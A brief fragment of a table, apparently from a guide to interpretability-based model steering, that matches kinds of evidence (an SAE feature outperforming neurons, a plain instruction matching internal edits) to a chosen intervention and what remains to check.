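| An SAE feature matches the target inputs with better precision and recall than the best neuron, and its reconstruction error is small | An SAE feature | Its weaker activations and its effect on the output |
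| No option beats a plain instruction at the same level of side effects | No internal change | Inputs on which the model ignores the instruction |
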